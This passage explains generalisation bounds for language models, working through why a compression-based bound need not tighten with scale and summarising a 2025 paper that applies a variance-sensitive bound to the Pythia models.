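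The formula also shows why scale alone need not tighten the bound. If a model stores 4 bits per weight and trains on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation, the square root is about 0.26 at every size. If the smoothed loss has a range of 20 bits, the allowance is about 5 bits per token, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues bounded the generalisation gap using an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies between tokens, and so relies less on the worst possible loss. They applied it to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, larger models had smaller bounds because their loss varied less and storing their weights at low precision did less damage. Unlike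 Dziugaite and Roy's bounds, these reproduce the direction of the size effect, but calculating them requires measurements of trained models. The paper does not derive the power law by which the models' training loss falls.
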